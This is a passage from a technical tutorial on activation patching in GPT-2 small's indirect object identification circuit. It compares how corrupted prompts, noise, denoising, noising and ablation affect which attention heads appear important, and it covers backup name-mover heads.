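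Without L9H9, later heads compensate for most of the lost logit difference. L10H7's contribution becomes less negative, which adds about 1 to the logit difference, and the backup name mover L10H10 adds about 0.8. LayerNorm also scales up everything else by about 4%, which is far too little to explain the compensation.

The same thing can happen in denoising. L9H9's direct effect alone would give it a recovery score of about 0.84, because the patch replaces a contribution of −2.99 with one of +2.99. But its score in the notebook comes from a plot whose axes stop at 0.5, so later heads must be cancelling a good part of the direct effect.

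Adding up the scores of several heads can also count the same information more than once. If a model had one early head that passed the signal to one middle head, which passed it to one late head, with no other route, patching any of the three would restore the clean answer. Each would score 1, and the total would be 3. GPT-2 small has several heads at each step, but L5H5's score still includes effects that reach the output through L8H6 and L9H9. Measuring how much a group of heads restores together requires patching the whole group in one run.

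## How the corrupted prompt changes which heads look important

The list of ten heads in the TransformerLens notebook depends on the S2 swap. With a different corrupted prompt, the same sweep can find all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda tested this with the denoising set-up they used to compare metrics: 500 IOI sentences, one head patched at a time, and a cut-off of two standard deviations from the average effect.

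### Swapping S2 or adding noise to it

Their main experiments corrupted only S2, either by swapping the name or by adding Gaussian noise to its embedding. With the logit difference as the metric, they detected these heads:

| Class | S2 swap | Noise on S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 (L3H0) |
| Induction | 1 of 2 (L5H5) | 1 of 2 (L5H5) |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 (L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | 3 of 4 (L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) |
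| Name mover | 1 of 3 (L9H9) | 1 of 3 (L9H9) |
| Negative name mover | 2 of 2 (L10H7, L11H10) | 2 of 2 (L10H7, L11H10) |

The counts leave out the "fuzzy" heads. Neither method detected any previous token heads or backup name movers.

Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, but the S2 swap finds only seven of the circuit's 26 heads. The most serious omissions are the name movers L9H6 and L10H0, which no metric detected with either method. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit also takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

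With logit difference, the swap and the noise give lists of important heads that differ by only one head, L3H0. The lists differ more with the other metrics Zhang and Nanda used. With KL divergence, the noise list lacked two heads from the swap list, L8H10 and L9H9, and added L0H10. With probability, it lacked the same two heads and added L0H10, L3H0 and L11H10. Logit difference therefore gives the most stable list, and it also detects negative heads, which probability can miss.

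The notebook's ten heads include all seven from the S2 swap, plus L3H0, L6H9 and L7H3. The two lists are consistent, because a head can have a clear effect and still fall below the two-standard-deviation cut-off. The cut-off also depends on the other heads in the sweep. If ten heads have a recovery score of 0.10 each and the other 134 score 0, the cut-off is 0.058 and all ten pass. If three of the other heads scored 0.50 instead, the cut-off would rise to 0.167 and the original ten would all fail. An undetected head may therefore be weak only in comparison with the strongest heads in the same sweep.

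### Corrupting the first clause instead

In an appendix, Zhang and Nanda left S2 unchanged and corrupted S1 and IO, either with two unrelated names or with noise. In the running example, the new-names version is "Alice and Bob ... John". They tried both versions with three metrics and detected all three name movers in five of the six combinations. With new names and probability as the metric, they detected only L9H9. The two negative name movers appeared only with the logit difference, under both kinds of corruption.

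No other heads passed the cut-off. Three of the seven heads detected under the S2 swap are S-inhibition heads, and none of them was detected here.

The reason is that a name mover needs to know both where to attend and what to copy, and the two corruptions change different parts of this:

| | Clean prompt | S2 swap | New names at S1 and IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | John and Mary ... John | John and Mary ... Mary | Alice and Bob ... John |
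| Position the name movers avoid | 2 | 4 | neither |
| Names available at positions 2 and 4 | John, Mary | John, Mary | Alice, Bob |

With the S2 swap, "Mary" is still in the prompt for the name movers to copy, but they attend to the wrong position. Restoring one S-inhibition head can shift the attention of all the name movers, while restoring one name mover fixes only that head's output.

When the corrupted prompt has new names at S1 and IO, improving the name movers' attention only directs it to "Bob", so the effect must come from heads whose clean output already contains "Mary". These are the name movers and, with the opposite sign, the negative name movers.

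This doesn't fully explain why L9H6 and L10H0 show up only when the first clause changes. A name mover's direct effect should give about the same recovery score under both corruptions, because the S2 swap doubles both the effect and the denominator. Later heads may cancel less of the effect when the first clause has new names. Under the S2 swap, a patched name mover writes "Mary" at END, and the negative name movers can attend to "Mary" in the prompt and lower its logit. With new names, the prompt contains no "Mary" for them to attend to. A student could test this by patching L9H6 under each corruption and measuring how much L10H7's direct contribution changes.

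Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens whenever the task allows it, and *How to think about activation patching* recommends using several types of clean and corrupted input to isolate each circuit in turn. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, does this with one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that when researchers test a whole circuit, the task it has to perform also depends on what they put in place of the rest of the model.

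*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) uses this dependence as a benchmark. It tests whether a method can distinguish the patch effects of one IOI corruption from those of another. In its main pair, both corrupted prompts contain the target name twice and the other name once, so a method can't distinguish them by how often each name appears.

### Why value and pattern patches can both fail

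Using new names at S1 and IO also changes the results of patching a head's values and attention pattern separately. Under the S2 swap, the two scores add up to roughly the score for patching the head's whole output. With new names, both scores can be near zero for a name mover even when patching its whole output has a large effect.

In this invented example, attention to "Mary" adds its weight to the logit difference, attention to "John" subtracts its weight, and attention to other names adds nothing. In the clean run, the name mover puts 0.1 of its attention on position 2 and 0.6 on position 4. In the corrupted run, no name is repeated, so the head puts 0.3 on each position.

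| Patch | Weights on positions 2 and 4 | Names read there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.3 | Alice, Bob | 0 |
| Attention pattern | 0.1, 0.6 | Alice, Bob | 0 |
| Value vectors | 0.3, 0.3 | John, Mary | 0 |
| Whole output | 0.1, 0.6 | John, Mary | 0.5 |

Patching in only the clean pattern makes the head attend mostly to position 4, which holds "Bob". Patching in only the clean values supplies "Mary" and "John" equally strongly. Only patching the whole output combines the right position with the right name. In the earlier formula for a head's output, the entire effect therefore comes from the ΔA × Δv term, which was small under the S2 swap.

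If the heatmaps for patching values and patterns are both blank, a student might think the code is broken. Patching values and patterns together in one run would show whether it is, since this should reproduce the score from patching the whole output.

### The ABC prompt

The ABC prompt, "Alice and Bob ... Carol", changes both the first clause and S2. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers with this prompt too when they used the logit difference.

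Based on the circuit, the rest of the heatmap should look much like the one for new names at S1 and IO, because neither corrupted prompt has a repeated name or contains "Mary". Patching in the clean outputs of the name movers should therefore raise the logit difference, while patching in those of the S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads should have little effect. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads with ABC prompts, but they patched corrupted activations into the clean run.

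In a single-head denoising sweep, changing all the names is therefore a poor way to find all relevant components, although Heimersheim and Nanda's table lists it for that purpose.

### What Gaussian noise does to the model

Noise on S2 gives nearly the same list of heads as the S2 swap when the metric is the logit difference. But Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the missing name, and they offer three pieces of evidence.

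On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO. The S2 swap preserves this pattern but exchanges the two names' roles. With noise on S2, the heads put 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that the noise disrupts the name movers' mechanism as well as removing information.

An even split isn't strong evidence of damage, because a model that worked normally but had no information about which name was repeated might also divide its attention between the two. The S2 swap is a poor comparison because it still repeats a name. "John and Mary ... Alice" would be better, since it removes the repetition using an ordinary name. If the name movers divided their attention in the same way on that prompt, the missing repetition would be enough to explain the split.

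Next, Zhang and Nanda patched the clean values of the S-inhibition heads into both corrupted runs. Under the S2 swap, this gave a recovery score of 1.04, slightly above the clean run, and brought the name movers' attention nearly back to normal. Under noise, the score was only 0.49 and the attention did not return to normal.

This is better evidence because both corrupted prompts still have "John" and "Mary" in the first clause. Once the name movers get the clean signal about where to attend, they should be able to copy "Mary" in either run. Zhang and Nanda speculate that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers in the noised run.

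Another explanation is possible if the patch covered only the value vectors, as the word "values" suggests. The S-inhibition heads would then have kept their attention weights from the noised run. If the noise made them attend less to S2, they would pick up little of the clean value there, and the name movers would not get the full signal. Patching the heads' whole outputs would avoid this problem, so a score near 1 would point to the S-inhibition heads' own attention, while a score near 0.5 would support Zhang and Nanda's explanation. In both cases the noise would have disturbed more than the identity of the repeated name.

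Wang and colleagues found that L0H10, a fuzzy duplicate token head, supports the right answer through the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which affect how much those heads attend to S2. Restoring its clean output should therefore help. But when noise was used to corrupt the prompt, Zhang and Nanda detected L0H10 as a negative head with both probability and KL divergence. Its effect on the logit difference was also negative, but smaller and below the cut-off. The S2 swap produced none of these negative effects.

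Zhang and Nanda found that the head's attention to S1 largely disappears under noise. That makes sense for a head in layer 0, which reads the noisy embedding directly. But the patch replaces the head's faulty output with its normal one, so the fault in the head can't fully explain a negative score. Later parts of the model must also respond differently to a normal signal mixed with a noisy embedding.

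### How far to distrust noise

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated, and they leave a closer test to future work. They still see noise as a fallback for prompts with no suitable replacement of the same length.

Their results on other tasks support this caution. In one task, GPT-2 small again served as the model and had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the metric, replacing "45" with "01" detected five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. Corrupting the prompt with noise detected only three of those five, plus five other heads, three of which had negative effects. On the Python docstring task, noise detected seven positive and four negative heads at the last token, while replacing the word detected four positive heads.

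However, noise doesn't always exaggerate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. A student therefore can't correct results obtained with noise by scaling them down.

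*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced this form of noise corruption, repeated its experiments with noise matched to the distribution of real token embeddings and with uniform noise. Both produced effects large enough to use, although those from uniform noise were smaller. This suggests that the method doesn't depend heavily on the shape of the noise, but the experiments didn't compare noise with real words.

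*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) repeated its main measurements with neutral words in place of noise. With noise, the model had produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, including repeated characters and fragments of code. All the study's claims about the structure of the mechanism still held with neutral words. Noise can evidently locate a mechanism correctly even when it ruins the output, but the researchers could only know that after repeating the measurements with neutral words.

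The study also warns that noise can inflate recovery scores by lowering the corrupted baseline. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3 and the patched one is 1. The recovery score is 0.33 if the corrupted value is 0, and 0.67 if it is −3. This assumes the patched value is the same in both cases. If the patch instead adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, a lower baseline reduces the score, as with the S2 swap compared with an ABC prompt. The raw logit differences show which case applies.

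For the IOI exercise there is little reason to use noise at all, since a third name at S2 also hides the repetition.

### Predicting the heatmap before running it

The table below covers denoising one head at a time, unless otherwise noted, with the logit difference as the metric. M marks a measured result, and P marks a prediction from the published circuit. "Raises" and "lowers" refer to the logit difference.

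| Class | S2 swap | Noise on S2 | Third name at S2 | Name exchange | New names at S1 and IO | ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | M: 0 of 2 | M: 0 of 2 | P: little effect | P: raises | M: 0 of 2 | P: little effect |
| Duplicate token | M: 0 of 2 | M: 1 of 2 | P: raises | P: little effect | M: 0 of 2 | P: little effect |
| Induction | M: 1 of 2 | M: 1 of 2 | P: raises | P: little effect | M: 0 of 2 | P: little effect |
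| S-inhibition | M: 3 of 4 | M: 3 of 4 | P: raises | M: 0.25 for all four together | M: 0 of 4 | P: little effect |
| Name mover | M: 1 of 3 | M: 1 of 3 | P: raises | P: raises | M: 3 of 3 | P: raises |
| Negative name mover | M: 2 of 2 | M: 2 of 2 | P: lowers | P: lowers | M: 2 of 2 | M: 2 of 2 |

The measured counts come from Zhang and Nanda. The 0.25 is calculated from a result by Wang and colleagues, who patched the four S-inhibition heads in the opposite direction and saw the logit difference fall from 3.55 to 1.77, a change of 1.78. Exchanging the names twice gives back the original sentence, so either prompt can serve as the clean one, and the same change applies to denoising. Dividing 1.78 by the gap of 7.10 gives 0.25.

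The same calculation for the S2 swap gives 6.71/7.10, or 0.95, which is reasonably close to the 1.04 that Zhang and Nanda measured. The S-inhibition heads restore nearly all of the logit difference under the S2 swap and only a quarter under the other corruption, although both corrupted prompts have "Mary" at S2 and "John" as the right answer.

To fill in a column, a student can write down what each class of head outputs on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt. If the two outputs are the same, patching one over the other does nothing. If they differ, the student follows the clean output through the rest of the corrupted run and works out whether it would favour "Mary" or "John". For the name exchange, "Mary and John ... Mary", this goes as follows:

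1. **Duplicate token and induction heads.** At S2, they signal that the name is a repeat and that it first occurred at position 2. This is true of both prompts, so patching should have little effect.
2. **S-inhibition heads.** They pass on the same position in both runs but a different name. Only the token signal changes, and the formula fitted by Wang and colleagues predicts a rise of 2 × 0.99, or 1.98 logits, for the four heads together. That is a recovery score of 0.28, close to the 0.25 in the table.
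3. **Name movers.** They attend to position 4 in both runs, where they find "Mary" in the clean prompt and "John" in the corrupted one. Their clean output should raise the logit difference. Patching their values should now work and patching their attention patterns should not, the reverse of what happens with the S2 swap.
4. **Negative name movers.** They read the same names as the name movers and write with the opposite sign, so their clean output should lower the logit difference.

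The previous token heads are unusual because patching them should give a positive score, but the model would reach "Mary" by attending to position 2, which it avoids in the clean run. In the corrupted run, these heads record "Mary" at position 3, while their clean outputs record "John" there and "Mary" at position 5. After the patch, the induction heads at S2 match "Mary" to position 5, so they signal that the repeated name was at position 4. The name movers then attend less to position 4, where "John" is, and more to "Mary" at position 2.

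The order swap has no column because its recovery score breaks down, but the same reasoning applies to raw logit differences. In "Mary and John ... John", the clean S-inhibition outputs steer the name movers away from position 2, where "Mary" now is. Patching clean activations into this prompt should therefore make the model worse at the task. By the same symmetry, patching all four heads should lower the logit difference by the 4.54 that Wang and colleagues measured.

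Predicting the sign of an effect is safer than predicting whether a head will pass a cut-off. Given the circuit, all three name movers should have positive scores under the S2 swap, but only L9H9 passed Zhang and Nanda's test. Without a written prediction, a student could easily accept L9H9 as the only name mover. If they had predicted three detections, they would have to look for a reason the other two didn't pass, and would probably find the later heads that compensate.

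## Denoising, noising and what each direction shows

Every sweep described above uses denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests something different.

Denoising patches one clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer "Mary". Noising patches corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt. If the model then stops answering "Mary", the activations that were replaced are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

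### AND and OR circuits

To show why, they imagine three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Each component is on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

Suppose C needs both inputs, so C = A AND B:

1. **Denoise A.** A becomes 1, but B is still 0, so C stays at 0 and the behaviour doesn't return. The same happens with B.
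2. **Noise A.** A becomes 0, so C falls to 0 and the behaviour breaks. The same happens with B.

Now suppose either input is enough, so C = A OR B:

1. **Denoise A.** A becomes 1, which turns C on and restores the behaviour, although B is still 0.
2. **Noise A.** A becomes 0, but B is still 1, so C stays on and nothing changes.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. If A and B contribute equally, patching either one has half the full effect, whether by denoising or noising.

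| Circuit | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | no effect | breaks the behaviour | C | A, B, C |
| OR | restores the behaviour | no effect | A, B, C | C |
| ADDER | restores half | removes half | A, B, C | A, B, C |

In their paragraph on the OR circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where they clearly mean noising, so it's safer to follow the logic than their wording.

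Running both directions can therefore help identify the type of circuit. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND if only noising finds it, as part of an OR if only denoising finds it, and as part of an ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the cut-off for denoising is higher, some ADDER inputs will pass only the noising test and look like AND inputs.

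Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss part of every OR. Some of them remove components one after another without restoring them. Removing A from an OR of A and B doesn't change the output, but it makes B necessary, so the method keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. An ordinary noising sweep restores each component before testing the next, so it finds neither.

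### Why a late component can restore everything

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another easily misread property of denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head's clean output isn't enough because "Peace" is still missing, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" isn't enough without "Nobel".

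The neuron is sufficient because the model computed its clean value from clean inputs. Copying that value into the corrupted run also brings in the result of the earlier computation, so it no longer matters that the head in layer 0 is still processing random words. A high denoising score for a late component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are unimportant.

The same thing happens on the IOI task. Under the S2 swap, patching in the clean activations of the four S-inhibition heads restores the whole logit difference, even though the duplicate token and induction heads that feed them are still corrupted. The four heads form a cross-section of the circuit, which is Heimersheim and Nanda's term for a set of components that all the relevant information passes through. Denoising one complete cross-section is enough to restore the behaviour, but keeping the behaviour while noising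 everything else requires leaving the full circuit clean.

### When both directions give the same heatmap

With the eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook, a noising sweep run to see which heads are necessary gives no information beyond the denoising sweep. In every cell of every heatmap, the average noising score is the average denoising score with its sign reversed.

The reason is that the S2 swap of each sentence is also in the batch. Take one pair:

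- p is "John and Mary ... John", and its answer is "Mary".
- q is "John and Mary ... Mary", and its answer is "John".

Let M be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The logit difference is M when p is the clean prompt and −M when q is the clean prompt. The notation q←p means a run on q with one activation copied from a run on p.

When p is the clean prompt, denoising copies from p into q. The recovery is:

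M(q←p) − M(q)

When q is the clean prompt, noising also copies from p into q, because p is now the corrupted prompt. The damage is the clean value minus the patched value:

−M(q) − (−M(q←p)) = M(q←p) − M(q)

The average recovery from denoising equals the average damage from noising because both come from the same patched runs. The only difference is which sentence the experimenter calls clean. Each sentence in the batch serves once as the clean prompt, so each recovery has a matching damage. The scores are also equal because the denominator is 7.10 logits in both cases.

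For example, suppose a patch into q raises M from −3.20 to −2.20. Viewed as denoising, the patch recovers 1 logit in favour of "Mary". Viewed as noising, it does 1 logit of damage, because it lowers the logit difference in favour of "John" from 3.20 to 2.20.

The result holds for heads, attention patterns, the residual stream and groups of heads, because it doesn't depend on what the patch copies. It does require that the corrupted prompts be the same set of sentences as the clean prompts, and that the metric change sign when the answer changes. The probability of the right answer fails the second condition, because denoising would use the probability of "Mary" from the patched run and noising would use the probability of "John". A large random dataset with both name orders approximately meets the first condition, so its two heatmaps should nearly match, but a dataset with only BABA sentences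 doesn't meet it at all.

This makes noising an easy test of the code on the eight prompts, since any mismatch beyond rounding means there is a bug. But the matching heatmaps don't show that every important head is both necessary and sufficient, because the averages can't distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

### Splitting the batch by name order

An asymmetry can still exist inside the batch. Suppose a component chooses the second name in the first clause only if A and B both signal it, and otherwise chooses the first name. This is an AND for sentences whose answer is the second name. For sentences whose answer is the first name it works as an OR, because either input can produce the right answer. Patching A alone would give these scores:

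| Sentences | Answer | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject named first (BABA) | second name | 0 | −1 |
| Indirect object named first (ABBA) | first name | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When scores are averaged over the two name orders, A looks like half of an ADDER, but scoring each order separately shows the AND. Denoising alone is enough for this, because the denoising score in one row is the noising score in the other row with its sign reversed.

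Each pair in the notebook has one sentence of each kind, so the split is easy to make. The average clean logit difference is 4.55 when the subject comes first and 2.56 when the indirect object comes first. Each group's corrupted runs are the other group's clean runs, so the gap between clean and corrupted is 7.10 in both groups.

However, the two groups start from different corrupted values, −2.56 when the subject comes first and −4.55 when the indirect object does. A patch that destroys all information about the names brings the logit difference to 0, which gives recovery scores of 0.36 and 0.64 respectively. A difference of that size between the groups could therefore come from lost name information rather than an AND. Each group also has only four sentences, with different names as the answers, so a student would need more prompts before drawing a conclusion.

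### ABC prompts in both directions

The symmetry disappears with ABC prompts. "Alice and Bob ... Carol" has no right answer, so it can't serve as the clean prompt, and the two directions patch into very different runs.

The S-inhibition heads should show this most clearly. In denoising, patching in their clean output should hardly change the logit difference, because the ABC run has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. In noising, their output from the ABC run replaces the signal that stops the name movers from attending to "John". The clean prompt contains both names, so the name movers can now copy "John" and the logit difference should fall.

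This is an AND circuit, because a name mover writes "Mary" only when its attention is directed to the right position and "Mary" is at that position. Denoising the S-inhibition heads supplies only the first condition, while noising them removes it from a run that meets both.

So far this is reasoning from the published circuit. Wang and colleagues tested noising, because their path patching always copied activations from ABC prompts into IOI prompts. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads together along the route to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The closest comparison for denoising these heads is Zhang and Nanda's experiment, which put new names at S1 and IO. That prompt has no "Mary" either, and they detected none of the four heads.

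The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the token and position signals gives a logit difference of 0 when both signals are zero. Noising all four heads from an ABC prompt might therefore remove nearly all of the 3.55 logits, while denoising them restores almost nothing. This is a rough extrapolation, because they didn't fit the formula to any prompt without a position signal.

The table compares denoising and noising for each class of head. M marks a measured result, and P marks a prediction based on the circuit. The only measured result in the denoising column comes from Zhang and Nanda, who detected both negative name movers when they patched clean activations into ABC runs.

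| Class | Denoising: clean into ABC | Noising: ABC into clean | Route measured in noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | P: raises | M: large drop | Straight to the logits |
| Negative name mover | M: lowers | M: large rise | Straight to the logits |
| S-inhibition | P: little effect | M: drop | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token and induction | P: little effect | M: drop | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
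| Previous token | P: little effect | M: drop | Keys of the induction heads |

With ABC prompts, noising is therefore the better direction for finding the early and middle heads. An ordinary noising sweep won't reproduce the measured column exactly, because later heads' outputs also change. Wang and colleagues held every other head at its clean value to measure a head's direct effect on the logits, which is partly why all three name movers stood out in their results.

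### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation also tests necessity, but it doesn't need a second prompt. The experimenter overwrites an activation in the clean run with a fixed value and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour.

| Method | New value of the activation | Run it goes into | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Its value in the clean run | Corrupted | Is it sufficient? |
| Noising, or resample ablation | Its value in a corrupted run | Clean | Is it necessary? |
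| Zero ablation | Zeros | Clean | Is it necessary? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | Clean | Is it necessary? |

Zero ablation is the easiest to code but the hardest to interpret, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later layers may rely on that vector as a constant, and removing it can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation over ABC prompts instead. They averaged within each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

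Noising with a single ABC prompt removes similar information but replaces it with something specific, such as a signal about "Carol". Averaging over many prompts blends the signals for different names.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts over ablation in most situations. In their example, "The Colosseum is in", an activation might represent that the text is English, that it is about the Colosseum, or that it states a location. Zeroing the activation worsens the model's output if any of these matters, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Paired prompts also tend to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

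### Backup heads

All methods that test whether a component is necessary can underestimate its importance when the model compensates for its loss. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The TransformerLens notebook's test of L9H9 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Zeroing the head left a logit difference of 2.92 instead of the expected 0.57, so later parts of the model compensated for 2.35 logits, or 79% of what L9H9 had contributed. L10H7 and L10H10 account for about 1.8 logits of this compensation, and smaller changes elsewhere account for the other 0.5.

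Compensation is usually incomplete, so the original head's effect is still detectable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which compensation offset about 70% of the loss. In GPT-2 small, L9H9 still appears to matter, but its effect looks about a fifth as large as its direct contribution.

The eight backup name movers don't all behave alike. Wang and colleagues chose the heads with the largest direct effects after the knockout, excluding those already in another class. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the subject, and L9H7 attends to S2 and writes negatively.

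Knocking out the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 can't change the outputs of L9H0 and L9H7. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither receives the output of L9H6 or L9H9, and L10H0 is in a later layer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout might explain the compensation, but they didn't test this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it could favour models that still work when a part is missing.

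### A worked example of a hidden head

In this invented example, a name mover H adds 3 to the logit difference when it copies "Mary". A backup head K adds 2, but only if "Mary" is in the prompt and H hasn't already copied a name that the prompt contains. The corrupted prompt is an ABC prompt that doesn't contain "Mary".

| Run | H adds | K adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 3 |
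| ABC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise H | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise K | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Noise H and K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise H | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Denoise K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising H lowers the logit difference by only 1, because the backup offsets two thirds of H's effect. Denoising H raises it by the full 3. K can't offset any of this increase, because it added nothing in the ABC run.

Patching K alone doesn't reveal it in either direction. K is off in the clean run, so restoring its clean output doesn't help. In the OR circuit, by contrast, both inputs are on in the clean run, and denoising reveals them both. The only way to find K is to disable H first and then test K, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers.

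With the S2 swap, the backup hides the same amount of H's effect in both directions. H and K now copy "John" in the corrupted run, so the clean and corrupted baselines are 3 and −3. Denoising H changes its contribution from −3 to 3, but K adds −2 because H no longer copies "John". The resulting logit difference is 1, which gives a recovery score of 4/6, or 0.67. Noising H lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1, which is also a change of 4 out of 6.

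| Corruption | Denoising H | Noising H |
|---|---|---|
| ABC prompt | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| S2 swap | 0.67 | −0.67 |

A single head can therefore score anywhere from a third of the behaviour to all of it, although it always contributes 3 in the clean run.

### Are backup heads really a backup?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of self-repair, usually described as later heads detecting a loss and compensating for it, is an ordinary response that existed before the ablation. If a later head always opposes the name movers in proportion to what they write, removing the name movers will reduce that opposition, and the head will appear to help.

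A single ablation can't separate these explanations, because it shows the model only with the head and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 gradually. They used pairs of IOI sentences with the names exchanged and moved both heads' outputs from their values on one sentence towards their values on the other. They call the position along this path the dose, λ:

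- λ = 1 is the clean output.
- λ = 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither name.
- λ = −1 is the output from the sentence with the names exchanged.

At each dose they measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. They did this by swapping that head's output for the one it gave on the partner sentence, whose name movers they had moved by the same dose. They then fitted a straight line:

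contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the name movers, and γ is the strength of the response. A negative γ means the head counteracts the name movers. If a backup head switched on only once the signal was gone, its contribution would stay flat and then jump, which a straight line would fit badly.

Ten of the studied heads are in layers 10 and 11, where a change in layer 9 can reach them. Seven of them had a nearly linear response with a negative slope reliably different from zero.

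| Head | Role given in the paper | γ | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | no |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
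| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | no |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | no |

L11H6 isn't in the 26-head circuit, although the paper lists it as one of the published backup heads.

The evidence is convincing that L10H7 is not a backup head in any useful sense. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. Its contribution to the logit difference rises simply because it has less to suppress when L9H9 no longer promotes "Mary". Moving from the clean output to the midpoint raises that contribution by 0.89 logits, close to the increase of about 1 in the TransformerLens notebook.

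For L10H10, by contrast, the slope predicts a rise of about 0.02, but in the notebook the head adds 0.8 after L9H9 is zeroed, more than 40 times as much. The notebook counts only what L10H10 writes directly to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues include the responses of later heads. That difference may explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Alternatively, midpoint and zero ablation may be different kinds of removal. At the midpoint, the name movers still write an equal mixture of "Mary" and "John", whereas after zero ablation L9H9 writes neither. L10H10 could respond to the absence of any copied name, which would make it a real backup. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out heads that barely respond in the ordinary model and switch on only after an ablation. A student could test this by setting L9H9's output at END to the midpoint of each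 pair and measuring L10H10's direct contribution again. If the 0.8 disappears, it was a response to the zeros.

The small slopes are also less certain than the large one. When Ahmad and colleagues left the clean run out of the fit, two of the heads that should respond no longer passed, and L8H10, which comes before the name movers and can't respond to them, started to pass. They tested the line mainly at doses between the ones they had fitted, so other smooth curves might fit just as well. Beyond λ = −1, the response flattens.

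The paper changes the explanation for the largest part of the compensation in the notebook, about 1 logit out of 2.35, but doesn't yet explain the rest. It also doesn't make ablation scores more accurate, because a head's effect looks too small whether later heads become active or just counteract it less.

### How far an ablation moves a head

The dose scale is also a useful way to compare ablations. If a(x) is an activation on the clean prompt and a(x′) its value on the partner, then replacing it with any value v gives a dose of:

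λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of a(x) and a(x′), and Δ is a(x′) − a(x). If a(x) is 4 and a(x′) is −2, then m is 1 and Δ is −6. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = 2(1 − 0)/(−6), or −0.33. The experimenter meant only to remove the signal, but has also inserted a third of the opposite one.

Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the dataset is balanced, but not on every prompt. Ahmad and colleagues found that the median dose under mean ablation was close to 0 for L9H6 and L9H9, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. The two values in these pairs are usually close together, and a small Δ makes the dose large.

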